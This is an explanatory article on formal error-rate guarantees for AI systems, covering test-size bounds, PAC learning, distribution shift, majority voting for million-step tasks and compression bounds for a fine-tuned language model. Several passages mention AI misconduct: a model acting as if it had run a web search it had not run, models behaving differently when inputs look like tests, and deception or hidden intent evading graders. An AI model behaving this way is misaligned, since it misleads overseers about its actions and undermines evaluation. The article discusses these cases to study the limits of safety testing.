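# Formal Proofs of Error Rates for Real AI Systems, and How Useful They Are

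## What a statistical guarantee says and what it assumes

A statistical guarantee for an AI system is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, the system's error rate is below a stated bound. Unlike an ordinary test score, which describes only the cases tried, it also covers cases that nobody has tried yet. The basic mathematics comes from statistics. Doctors have long used its simplest version, and machine learning researchers have extended it since the 1980s. Statistical guarantees matter for AI safety because developers test their models before release and cite the results as evidence of safety, and because nobody can yet inspect a large neural network and work out what it will do on every input.

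Formal proofs of error rates exist for real AI systems, and some are short enough to follow in full. How useful they are depends on details beyond the headline error rate.

### A filter and 3,000 test cases

A developer has a filter that labels each message to a chatbot as dangerous or harmless, and she wants to know how often the label is wrong. She collects 3,000 messages that she did not use to build the filter, asks people to label them, runs the filter on them and finds no mistakes.

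To turn this result into a guarantee, she has to define three terms. The system is this filter, with its settings frozen. The source of cases is the stream of messages from which she took her 3,000. The failure event is a disagreement between the filter's label and the human one. She then needs two small numbers. The error tolerance, ε (epsilon), is the largest fraction of messages on which the filter can fail without violating the guarantee. The failure probability of the guarantee, δ (delta), is the chance that her 3,000 messages were so unrepresentative that the bound is false. Finally, she has to assume that all messages, in the test and afterwards, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from one unchanging source.

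The rest is arithmetic. If the filter's true error rate is p, it labels a random message correctly with probability 1 − p. Because the messages are independent, the chance of n correct labels in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than e^(−pn). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for p gives ln(1/δ)/n. For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3, which produces a rule that anyone can remember:

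after n independent tests with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence.

3,000 tests without an error show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves this for any classifier and any source of cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the same rule when colleagues report complication rates of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk could still be 3 per cent.

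The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the testing procedure, not of the filter. If the filter's true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, about one in twenty batches of 3,000 messages will still show no errors, and a developer who draws such a batch has no way of knowing that it is unusual. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often this happens at the test sizes AI developers use. The table gives some of its figures, plus a row for 3,000 tests calculated with the same formula.

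| Tests, all clean | Upper bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5.0% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

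Most real tests turn up some failures, and then the 3/n rule no longer applies. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, bounds the gap between measured and true error instead. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For 3,000 cases and δ = 0.05 the added term is about 2.2 percentage points, so a filter with a measured accuracy of 95 per cent has a true accuracy of at least about 92.8 per cent. The term shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 1.5 million cases. The formula also gives a loose bound when failures are rare, because it allows for the larger chance fluctuations that come with middling error rates. For the run of 3,000 cases without a failure, it gives a bound of 2.2 per cent, more than twenty times the 0.1 per cent given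 by the 3/n rule.

Langford therefore recommends calculating the exact binomial probabilities. For a rain forecaster with 38 errors in 100 days, the square-root formula gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 26 to 50 per cent for the true error, and the exact calculation gives 30 to 47 per cent. The common shortcut, the average plus or minus two standard deviations, is worse. It gives an interval of zero width for a perfect score, even though a finite test cannot show that the true error is zero.

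### Probably approximately correct

The pairing of ε and δ goes back to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which rules a program can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps, whatever the source of the examples. No learner can be certain of success, since it may draw a freak sample. It can't count on a perfect rule either, since some kinds of example are so rare that they may never turn up. Valiant's definition gives a little ground on both. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned rule misses at most a fraction 1/h of the cases it ought to recognise, and the computing time may grow only moderately as h does. One number did both jobs. Valiant remarked that two would be more precise, and the form now in use has two:

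P( error rate ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) form, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The developer's result has this form, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05.

Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose the urn holds ten types of marble in unknown proportions, and the goal is to draw a sample in which any missing types together make up less than 1 per cent of the urn. By Valiant's formula, about 2,900 draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99 per cent, whatever the proportions. Any types missing from such a sample are rare, but they could still be important.

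Valiant's theorems apply to a learning method before it has seen any data, and they need an extra assumption, called realisability, that the correct rule belongs to a known family. The developer's test does not need this assumption because she is checking a finished filter, not guaranteeing that training will succeed.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, propose PAC guarantees for systems such as self-driving cars and medical devices. They concede that these guarantees are weaker than a proof that failures never happen, but consider such a proof infeasible in practice because the environments are too uncertain. In early online debates about AI safety, critics of "guarantees" often took the word to mean certainty, when at least some of the people using it meant an error rate of at most ε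 with confidence at least 1 − δ.

### Where the cases come from

In Langford's framework the i.i.d. condition is "the only unverifiable assumption". A great deal rests on it.

Test cases in safety benchmarks are often not independent. Many prompts come in families, made up of a template and its paraphrases, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the rest. Kaur accounts for this with a standard correction from survey statistics. Under this correction, 3,000 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 inside each family, carry roughly as much information as 880 independent prompts. The problem is worse with human attackers, because an expert who sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the last has run only one trial.

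Sometimes it isn't clear what a count refers to. Kaur cites a report by the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, so nobody can recover the failure rate per response, which is the rate that users experience. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several developers and finds similar problems. One result from OpenAI concerned repeated attempts at a single task, while one from Anthropic counted tasks with 30 attempts at each. Neither count can go directly into a formula for independent trials, and a reported 0 per cent with no denominator supports no bound.

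The other half of the assumption is that the source stays the same. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to establish a guarantee and the cases met in use. Suppose the filter fails on every message in Welsh, but the test batch contained no Welsh. The filter could easily get a clean result, but it will fail most of the time if most users later write in Welsh. The theorem is still correct about the old source. Kaur shows that a clean result on one source places no upper limit on the failure rate on another, unless an added assumption links the two. Some methods replace i.i.d. with exchangeability, the slightly weaker condition that the order of the cases carries no information, but this kind of shift breaks that too.

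Kaur measured the gap between tests and use by comparing AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmarks are therefore unlike ordinary use, but they may still be close to what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Even if tests matched use, evaluators would have to decide which population they mean. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider population is more uncertain, and some pairs of models that differ clearly on the fixed questions do not differ clearly across that population.

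The best evidence on how much this matters for deployed chatbots comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. This is about as close to the right source as a developer can get before release, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real software environments, and little from changes in what users asked. Choosing a smaller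 δ does not help with such an error, because δ accounts only for the chance that a random sample is unrepresentative of its source.

The same researchers found that a detector built on GPT-5.2 classified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test, then tests and real conversations are different sources even when the request is identical.

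### Average cases and worst cases

The guarantees described so far are average-case guarantees, which hold on most inputs from a source. A worst-case guarantee holds on every input in a stated set. The difference matters most when somebody is trying to cause failures. A filter that errs on one message in a thousand works well on ordinary users' messages, but an attacker who finds a message that gets through can send it repeatedly, and the error rate on the attacker's messages is then 100 per cent.

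Worst-case proofs about neural networks do exist. A typical one establishes that no small alteration to a particular image will change the network's answer. In their 2023 survey of such tools, Bensalem and colleagues reported that methods giving firm bounds worked for networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons, while networks in practical use had millions or billions. For the larger networks, researchers mostly used sampling, which reintroduces ε and δ. Even for small networks, a proof about alterations to one image does not establish how the network will respond to the next image.

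### What the proof is about

People apply the word "guaranteed" to proofs about quite different objects, and much of the confusion over their value starts there.

The 3/n rule is a theorem about a measurement procedure. It requires no knowledge of how the filter works internally, so it applies to AI systems of any size, and would apply equally well to a surgeon or a coin. For the same reason, it can't be used to explain why the filter works or predict when it will stop working. The developer also has to finalize the filter before she sees the test cases. If she finds three mistakes, corrects them and reruns the same 3,000 messages, the formula does not apply to the second result because the test cases are no longer fresh.

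A proof can also concern one particular trained network. The worst-case tools above work this way, and so do many generalisation bounds, which limit the error on unseen cases using performance on the training cases. With these bounds, the developer doesn't have to set data aside for a test. But training selects one network out of an enormous number of candidates, and some candidates will fit the training cases by luck. In the simplest version of the bound, the added term in Hoeffding's formula therefore grows to √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ), where N is the number of candidates. With ten candidates the increase is slight. A network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 16 million possible settings. With 60,000 training examples, the formula limits its error to at most 961 percentage points above its training error. This bound is true but vacuous, because no error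 rate can exceed 100 per cent. In 2005 Langford described training-set bounds as historically too loose for real data, though improving.

The third possible object is an idealised algorithm that nobody runs, such as a learner that compares every possible explanation of its data with no limit on computing time. Asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens if data, training time and network size grow as large as necessary, are often about algorithms of this kind. Such a theorem can be correct and useful for understanding what is possible in principle, but it guarantees nothing about the filter until somebody shows that the real training process behaves enough like the ideal one. There is reason to expect that to be hard. Valiant proved that programs can learn three restricted families of logical formulas, and in the same paper gave an argument from cryptography that some functions are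 easy to compute but impossible to learn efficiently from examples.

### Four questions for any such proof

A statistical guarantee covers only the system in the theorem, so the first thing to check is whether people use that system. A bound on a fixed version of a filter stops applying to the product once the developer ships an update.

Testers can make sure that some of the assumptions hold, for example by keeping the test cases out of training. Other assumptions are about the future, and anyone can only watch for signs that those assumptions have failed.

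*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a proved failure rate of 1 in 1,000 allows a million failures daily. Larger tests help only up to a point. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would miss about nine times in ten. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent prompts without a failure can't halve the odds that a model has a given failure rate rather than half that rate, if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

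Finally, the guarantee may not cover the failures that matter. The error tolerance counts every mistake equally, so a joke labelled as dangerous counts as much as a working poison recipe labelled as harmless. The grader also has to recognise each failure, because the formula counts a missed one, such as an undetected deception, as a passed test. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on reading a model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

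## Voting to drive the error rate of a long task towards zero

The 3/n rule only measures an error rate, but other proofs cover ways to lower it. One of the oldest ways is to do the work several times and take a vote. This is most needed in long tasks, because small error rates compound. A language model that gets 99 per cent of steps right will finish a ten-step task without a mistake about nine times in ten, but a thousand-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts.

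The idea comes from early computing, when machines were built from parts that often failed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann treated error as an essential part of how a machine works. His designs included "majority organs", components that output the value most of their inputs have. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) summarises the result that, with enough redundancy, the error probability of the whole machine goes to zero. Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently, which he called the "simplified probability assumption".

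### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models. The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, says in its announcement *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight disks in an earlier Apple study.

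The new system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns a move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next step. It throws away answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because these are wrong more often.

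The researchers first measured the error rates of several models on random samples of steps. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model whose error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. They estimated that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The run finished without a wrong move and took more than 3.1 million calls, because a lead of three requires at least three votes per step.

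On its own, one success in one attempt shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of success is above 5 per cent, so any stronger claim about the next attempt has to come from the mathematics.

### The voting formula

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. Voting stops when one answer leads by k votes.

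Take k = 3 and a particular sequence of votes that the right answer wins by 5 to 2. Its probability is p⁵(1 − p)². If every vote in the sequence is swapped, the rival wins by 5 to 2, with probability p²(1 − p)⁵. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as the second. The same ratio holds for every possible sequence and its mirror image, because the winner always finishes exactly three votes ahead. The odds in favour of the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which gives

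P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a task of s steps, the probability of no errors is this number raised to the power s. The table shows the result for 1,048,575 steps.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a perfect run if p = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run if p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |
| 2 | effectively 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | over 99.99% |

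Each extra vote in the required lead divides the chance of a wrong step by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 when p = 0.99. Raising the lead from four to five would therefore be enough for a task 99 times as long, with over 100 million steps, at the same 98.9 per cent. For a small acceptable chance of failure η (eta), the required lead is roughly

k ≈ ln(s/η) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up. It grows with the logarithm of the task's length. With η = 0.05, the formula gives a lead of four for p = 0.99 and three for p = 0.999. Meyerson and colleagues picked their lead of three in this way, aiming for a 95 per cent chance of success.

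Long tasks stay affordable only if each call handles a single step, in which case the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s. If a call covers many steps, its answer will rarely match another call's exactly, and the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of steps per call.

### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

Repeated calls to one model with one prompt are independent in a narrow sense, since the model samples its words afresh each time. But the formula also assumes that p is the same at every step, which can be false even when the average is high.

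Suppose that on 1 step in 100,000 the model is right only 30 per cent of the time. A million-step task has about ten such steps, and they lower the average accuracy by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. But on each of them, voting with a lead of three picks the right answer only 7 per cent of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is about 6 in a million without voting and about 4 in a trillion with it. Requiring a larger lead reduces the chance with voting even further.

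A pilot test on a random sample of 10,000 steps would probably miss the problem, because the sample has only about a 9 per cent chance of including any of the ten bad steps. If there were only one bad step, the tester would have to test 95 per cent of all the steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a version of the voting theorem that allows for shared causes of error. As the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote tends to the probability that a shared cause has pushed the voters' accuracy below one half. If that never happens, voting still converges on the right answer, but more slowly. So the guarantee can still hold when errors are somewhat correlated, provided that the right answer is the most likely one at every step.

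In the million-step run it apparently was, though not always by much. In a pilot, two runs over the same 10,000 steps never went wrong on the same step. In the full run, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps if every step had been equally hard. The actual number was much higher when the researchers accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of answer lowered the number, which may have mattered more than the small gain in average accuracy.

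One step, number 10,241, took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the sampled wrong answers the model mistook the first disk in a list for the top one. Those answers contained the same illegal move but gave the resulting position in two different forms. MAKER counts only exact matches as votes for the same answer, so the wrong votes were split between the two. The right answer won, and its lead grew with further samples. The researchers acknowledge that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

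In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) showed this happening. They used the same lead-by-three rule on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places along a line. The model again received the winning strategy and made one move per call. The table gives success rates over 50 runs, with a dash where the paper reported no result.

| Pieces per side | Moves | o4-mini, voting | o4-mini, LEAD | GPT-5.2, voting | GPT-5.2, LEAD |
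|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% | – | – |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% | – | – |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | – | – | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | – | – | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | – | – | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | – | – | 0% | 80% |

In the GPT-5.2 voting column, success jumps between nearly always and never as the puzzle gets slightly longer, and no formula with a single p could produce that pattern. The result depends on whether a particular size contains a step that the model usually gets wrong. These steps mostly involve long rows of identical pieces, where o4-mini tends to drop a piece and GPT-5.2 tends to add one. In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, every disk has its own number, and o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8 per cent on every step of the puzzles tested, up to 12 disks.

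LEAD, the proposed remedy, has the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagree, and pools predictions made from different starting positions. On its hardest step in the 15-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2 was correct half the time when asked for that step directly, and every time when it started two moves earlier. For o4-mini with 12 pieces, LEAD used about four times as many tokens as plain voting. The simple formula doesn't apply to LEAD, because votes from different starting positions have different accuracies.

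### How often errors coincide

Researchers often express the overlap between errors as an effective number of votes. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation ρ (rho), they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent voters. This can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 a committee of a thousand is worth about ten.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between errors, for repeated answers from the same model to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated, as random sampling would suggest. Across questions, the correlation was 0.906, so thirty answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones.

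Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which used models to predict how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, so extra runs could not remove its errors. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found that voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score from 76 to 32 per cent on one measure of how well models check the steps of a mathematical solution. All of these tasks require more knowledge or judgement than moving a disk, so the results don't refute the Hanoi experiment, but they make it risky to generalise from it.

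Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models. The evidence on rewording is discouraging. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave each voter a different strategy for solving competition mathematics problems and found that the choice of model mattered far more than any change to the prompts.

Using different models looks more promising, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models mostly struggled with different steps. On broader tests, though, models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with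 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may therefore be the same.

Newer measurements agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families, used to grade answers, gave about as much information as two independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but voting couldn't reliably identify which. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between models of different families. It calculates that, at those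 correlations, a vote among infinitely many models, each 80 per cent accurate, would still leave 21 to 90 per cent of the single-model error.

These results weaken the case for *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes the same combination of small steps and voting for business use. Its proof assumes that the agents' outputs are independent. If so, five agents with a 5 per cent error rate reduce the error to 0.11 per cent, and 13 agents reduce it to 3.4 in a million. The design relies on a mixture of models to make the outputs independent. At a correlation of 0.3, 13 agents are equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

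### Tasks that split into small steps

Cognizant hopes to see systems like MAKER in hospitals, factories and government. The voting guarantee would apply there only if the task can be split into steps that a model can do from a short description of the current state, and if correct answers match closely enough to be counted as votes for the same answer.

Computer code often fails the matching condition, because many different programs can be correct. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples gained only 2 percentage points on one programming benchmark and half a point on a test of calling software functions. Running the code and using the results worked better, but this replaces the vote with a check. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that voting over three identical calls on legal documents changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction,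 even though paperwork seems better suited to voting because a form or contract often has one agreed reading.

The tasks that suit voting best tend to be ones that ordinary software can already do. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but defend the puzzle as a test of reliability. They distinguish executing a plan from finding one, which they call insight, and the Towers of Hanoi experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment, the models also had to work out how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved every five-digit problem tried and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones.

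In practice, many failures start with the plan or with a false description of the task's state. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems that combine several language models. The faults usually occurred early, mostly as bad decisions or fabrications about the task's state, and checks on individual steps would have caught few of them. Voting on each later step would not help either, because every voter would start from the same false description.

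Meyerson and colleagues also see benefits for safety. Each call has a narrow task and receives very little information, which makes it easier to audit, and they argue that separate calls would find it harder to collude. However, copies of one model can fail together without communicating. If an input reliably triggers a harmful answer, every copy will give it and the vote will be unanimous.

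## A proved accuracy bound for a fine-tuned language model

The voting formula requires the model's accuracy on a single step, which someone must measure first. Researchers in another branch of the theory try to prove a model's accuracy from its results on its own training data, without a separate test. This looked hopeless for language models with billions of parameters until recently. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) did it for a model with 4 billion parameters.

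The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which the Chinese company Alibaba has released for anyone to download and modify. The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts a task several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. Developers rely on RLVR to improve models at mathematics and programming. A model trained this way may get better only at the training tasks, and published experiments give conflicting results on how well the improvement carries over to new ones.

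### Why counting parameters gives useless bounds

The simplest generalisation bound has a penalty that grows with the number of candidate networks, and it was already vacuous for a network with a million weights. For Qwen3.5-4B, with 16 bits per weight and 456,285 training examples, the penalty would be about 22,000 percentage points. Other classical bounds replace the number of candidates with a measure of how flexible the family of candidates is. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way.

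Neural networks can fit training data with random labels, as Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. The family therefore includes networks that are perfect on the training data and wrong elsewhere, and a bound that holds for every network in the family has to allow for them.

The PAC-Bayes approach avoids this by treating the candidates unequally. Before seeing any data, the researcher gives each candidate h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. Each candidate then gets its own share, δ × P(h), of the total failure probability. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every candidate with its own share gives a bound that holds for all of them at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

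true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ),

where m is the number of training examples. If N candidates have equal weights, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln N, and nothing has been gained. But if training ends on a candidate that had a large weight from the start, the penalty is small. The weights have to be fixed in advance. The search for a good candidate can use any method at all.

A compression bound gives larger weights to candidates with shorter descriptions. A candidate that takes C bits to describe gets a weight of roughly 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 × C. This works because there are few short descriptions. Only about a thousand are ten bits long, so it would be surprising if one of them fitted half a million examples by luck. Ideally C would be the length of the shortest program that produces the candidate. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any working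 compression scheme gives an upper limit on it, which is enough for a valid bound.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to get meaningful error bounds for networks of realistic size. They extended a 2001 method, which had worked for networks with two hidden units, to networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples, by choosing the network to minimise the bound. Their networks were stochastic, with weights that vary randomly from one use to the next, and the guarantee covers the average error over those random weights.

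Lotfi and colleagues proved bounds for language models six years later, using a compressed form of training that worked for models with over 800 million parameters. They treated whole documents as the independent examples, since neighbouring words aren't independent. Larger models got better bounds, the opposite of what parameter counting predicts. But a bound only had to beat random guessing to count as non-vacuous, and a random guess at the next token from a vocabulary of 50,000 is wrong 99.998 per cent of the time.

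### Counting only what training changed

Zhu and colleagues start from a finished base model. Its weights are fixed before fine-tuning begins, so they don't add to C, which is the number of bits needed to reconstruct the change that fine-tuning made.

The proof also has to account for the randomness of the model's answers. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token and then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. Averaging over the possible answers directly isn't feasible, because there are astronomically many and each candidate model gives them its own probabilities. The Gumbel-max trick separates the randomness from the model. It draws a separate random number for each possible token from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape, and adds it to the token's score. The token with the highest total is then chosen. This gives every token exactly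 the same chance as before.

All the random numbers can now come from a table drawn up in advance, without reference to the model. Given a prompt and a table, each candidate model produces one definite answer. Hoeffding's inequality can then handle the random choice of prompts and, separately, the random choice of tables. The result is their Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every candidate update h,

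R(h) ≥ R̂(h) − Δ × (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

Here R(h) is the model's true average reward on new prompts from the same source, and R̂(h) is its average over m training prompts with n answers to each. Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, which is 1 when answers are either right or wrong. The 2 ln C term accounts for marking where the description ends, and the 1/√n term accounts for the randomness of the answers. In words, the true accuracy is at least the training accuracy minus a penalty that grows with the square root of the bits per training prompt.

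### From a large teacher to a tiny student

The usual way to fine-tune a model with less computing power is to freeze its weights and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Even a minimal standard adapter for a 4-billion-parameter model is more than 500 times too large for a useful bound, according to the same researchers' blog post, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026). Training a much smaller adapter directly with RLVR works poorly, because the model gets only one score for each whole answer.

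Zhu and colleagues could search by any method, so they first trained a teacher model with a large adapter. They then trained a student model with a tiny adapter, using the teacher's feedback on every token of the student's answers. The student's adapter builds its changes from random matrices fixed in advance, and training adjusts only 16 multipliers at each of 249 places in the model, for a total of 3,984. Finally, they rounded each multiplier to one of five values, a step called quantisation.

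The description of the student includes 80 bits for the five values. It also includes 4 bits for the level of rounding, because the researchers tried ten levels and chose the best, and a choice made after seeing the data must count toward the description's length. The rest records which value each multiplier takes. In programming and general knowledge, more than 80 per cent of the multipliers have the same value near zero, so the list compresses well. Each of the four updates fits in less than a kilobyte.

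The table shows the formula's results for the paper's bit counts, at 95 per cent confidence and with 64 answers per prompt. The total gap also includes 2.2 points because the researchers measured training accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 prompts instead of all of them.

| Task | Training prompts | Update (bits) | Main penalty (points) | Total gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
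| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

For mathematics, an update larger than about 1.3 million bits has a main penalty of more than 100 points, which makes the bound uninformative. The teachers' adapters were on average 14,796 times less compressible than the students'. An update of roughly their size, 100 million bits, would have a penalty of about 870 points.

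The proved accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, and 6 to 11 points below the student's accuracy on its training prompts. The base model is much harder to beat than a random guess. The students kept between 84 and 97 per cent of their teachers' accuracy. Without the teacher, the bounds were about 15 per cent lower on average.

The largest gain was in database queries, where the model has to turn a question in English into SQL. The base model got about 5 per cent of these right. Part of the gain may come from the model learning the required format, because the checker accepts an answer only if it appears between the correct markers.

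### A held-out test gives a tighter bound

A developer could instead set aside some prompts and test the finished model on them. With 10,000 fresh prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the model or the update. About 130 fresh prompts would be enough to match the 10.9-point gap that the compression bound gives for mathematics with 456,285 training prompts.

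Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 2 supports this, because it covers prompts that played no part in choosing the update and has no compression term. Even the 4,096 prompts they used to measure training accuracy would have given a margin of about 2 points if kept out of training. The developer could also skip the compression and test the teacher. Distillation and quantisation lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, before any penalty, in the three domains other than database queries.

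A compression bound does leave all the data available for training, but holding back 10,000 prompts takes only about 2 per cent of the mathematics collection. Holding data back hurts most when there is little of it, which is also when the bound is weakest. With 5,000 training prompts, the same 7,726-bit update would have a penalty of 73 points.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, worked on this case by bounding the choice of prompt instead of the weights. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech, and they set the weights with another prompt that described the task. An automatic search for a prompt with a good bound selected "Is this hate speech?" A much longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, did better on the training comments but worse on new ones.

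The short prompt's error rate was proved to be at most 46.8 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, while its measured test error was 11.2 per cent. During the search, the prompt got 13.1 per cent of 160 comments wrong. If those comments had not been used in the search, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of about 22 per cent.

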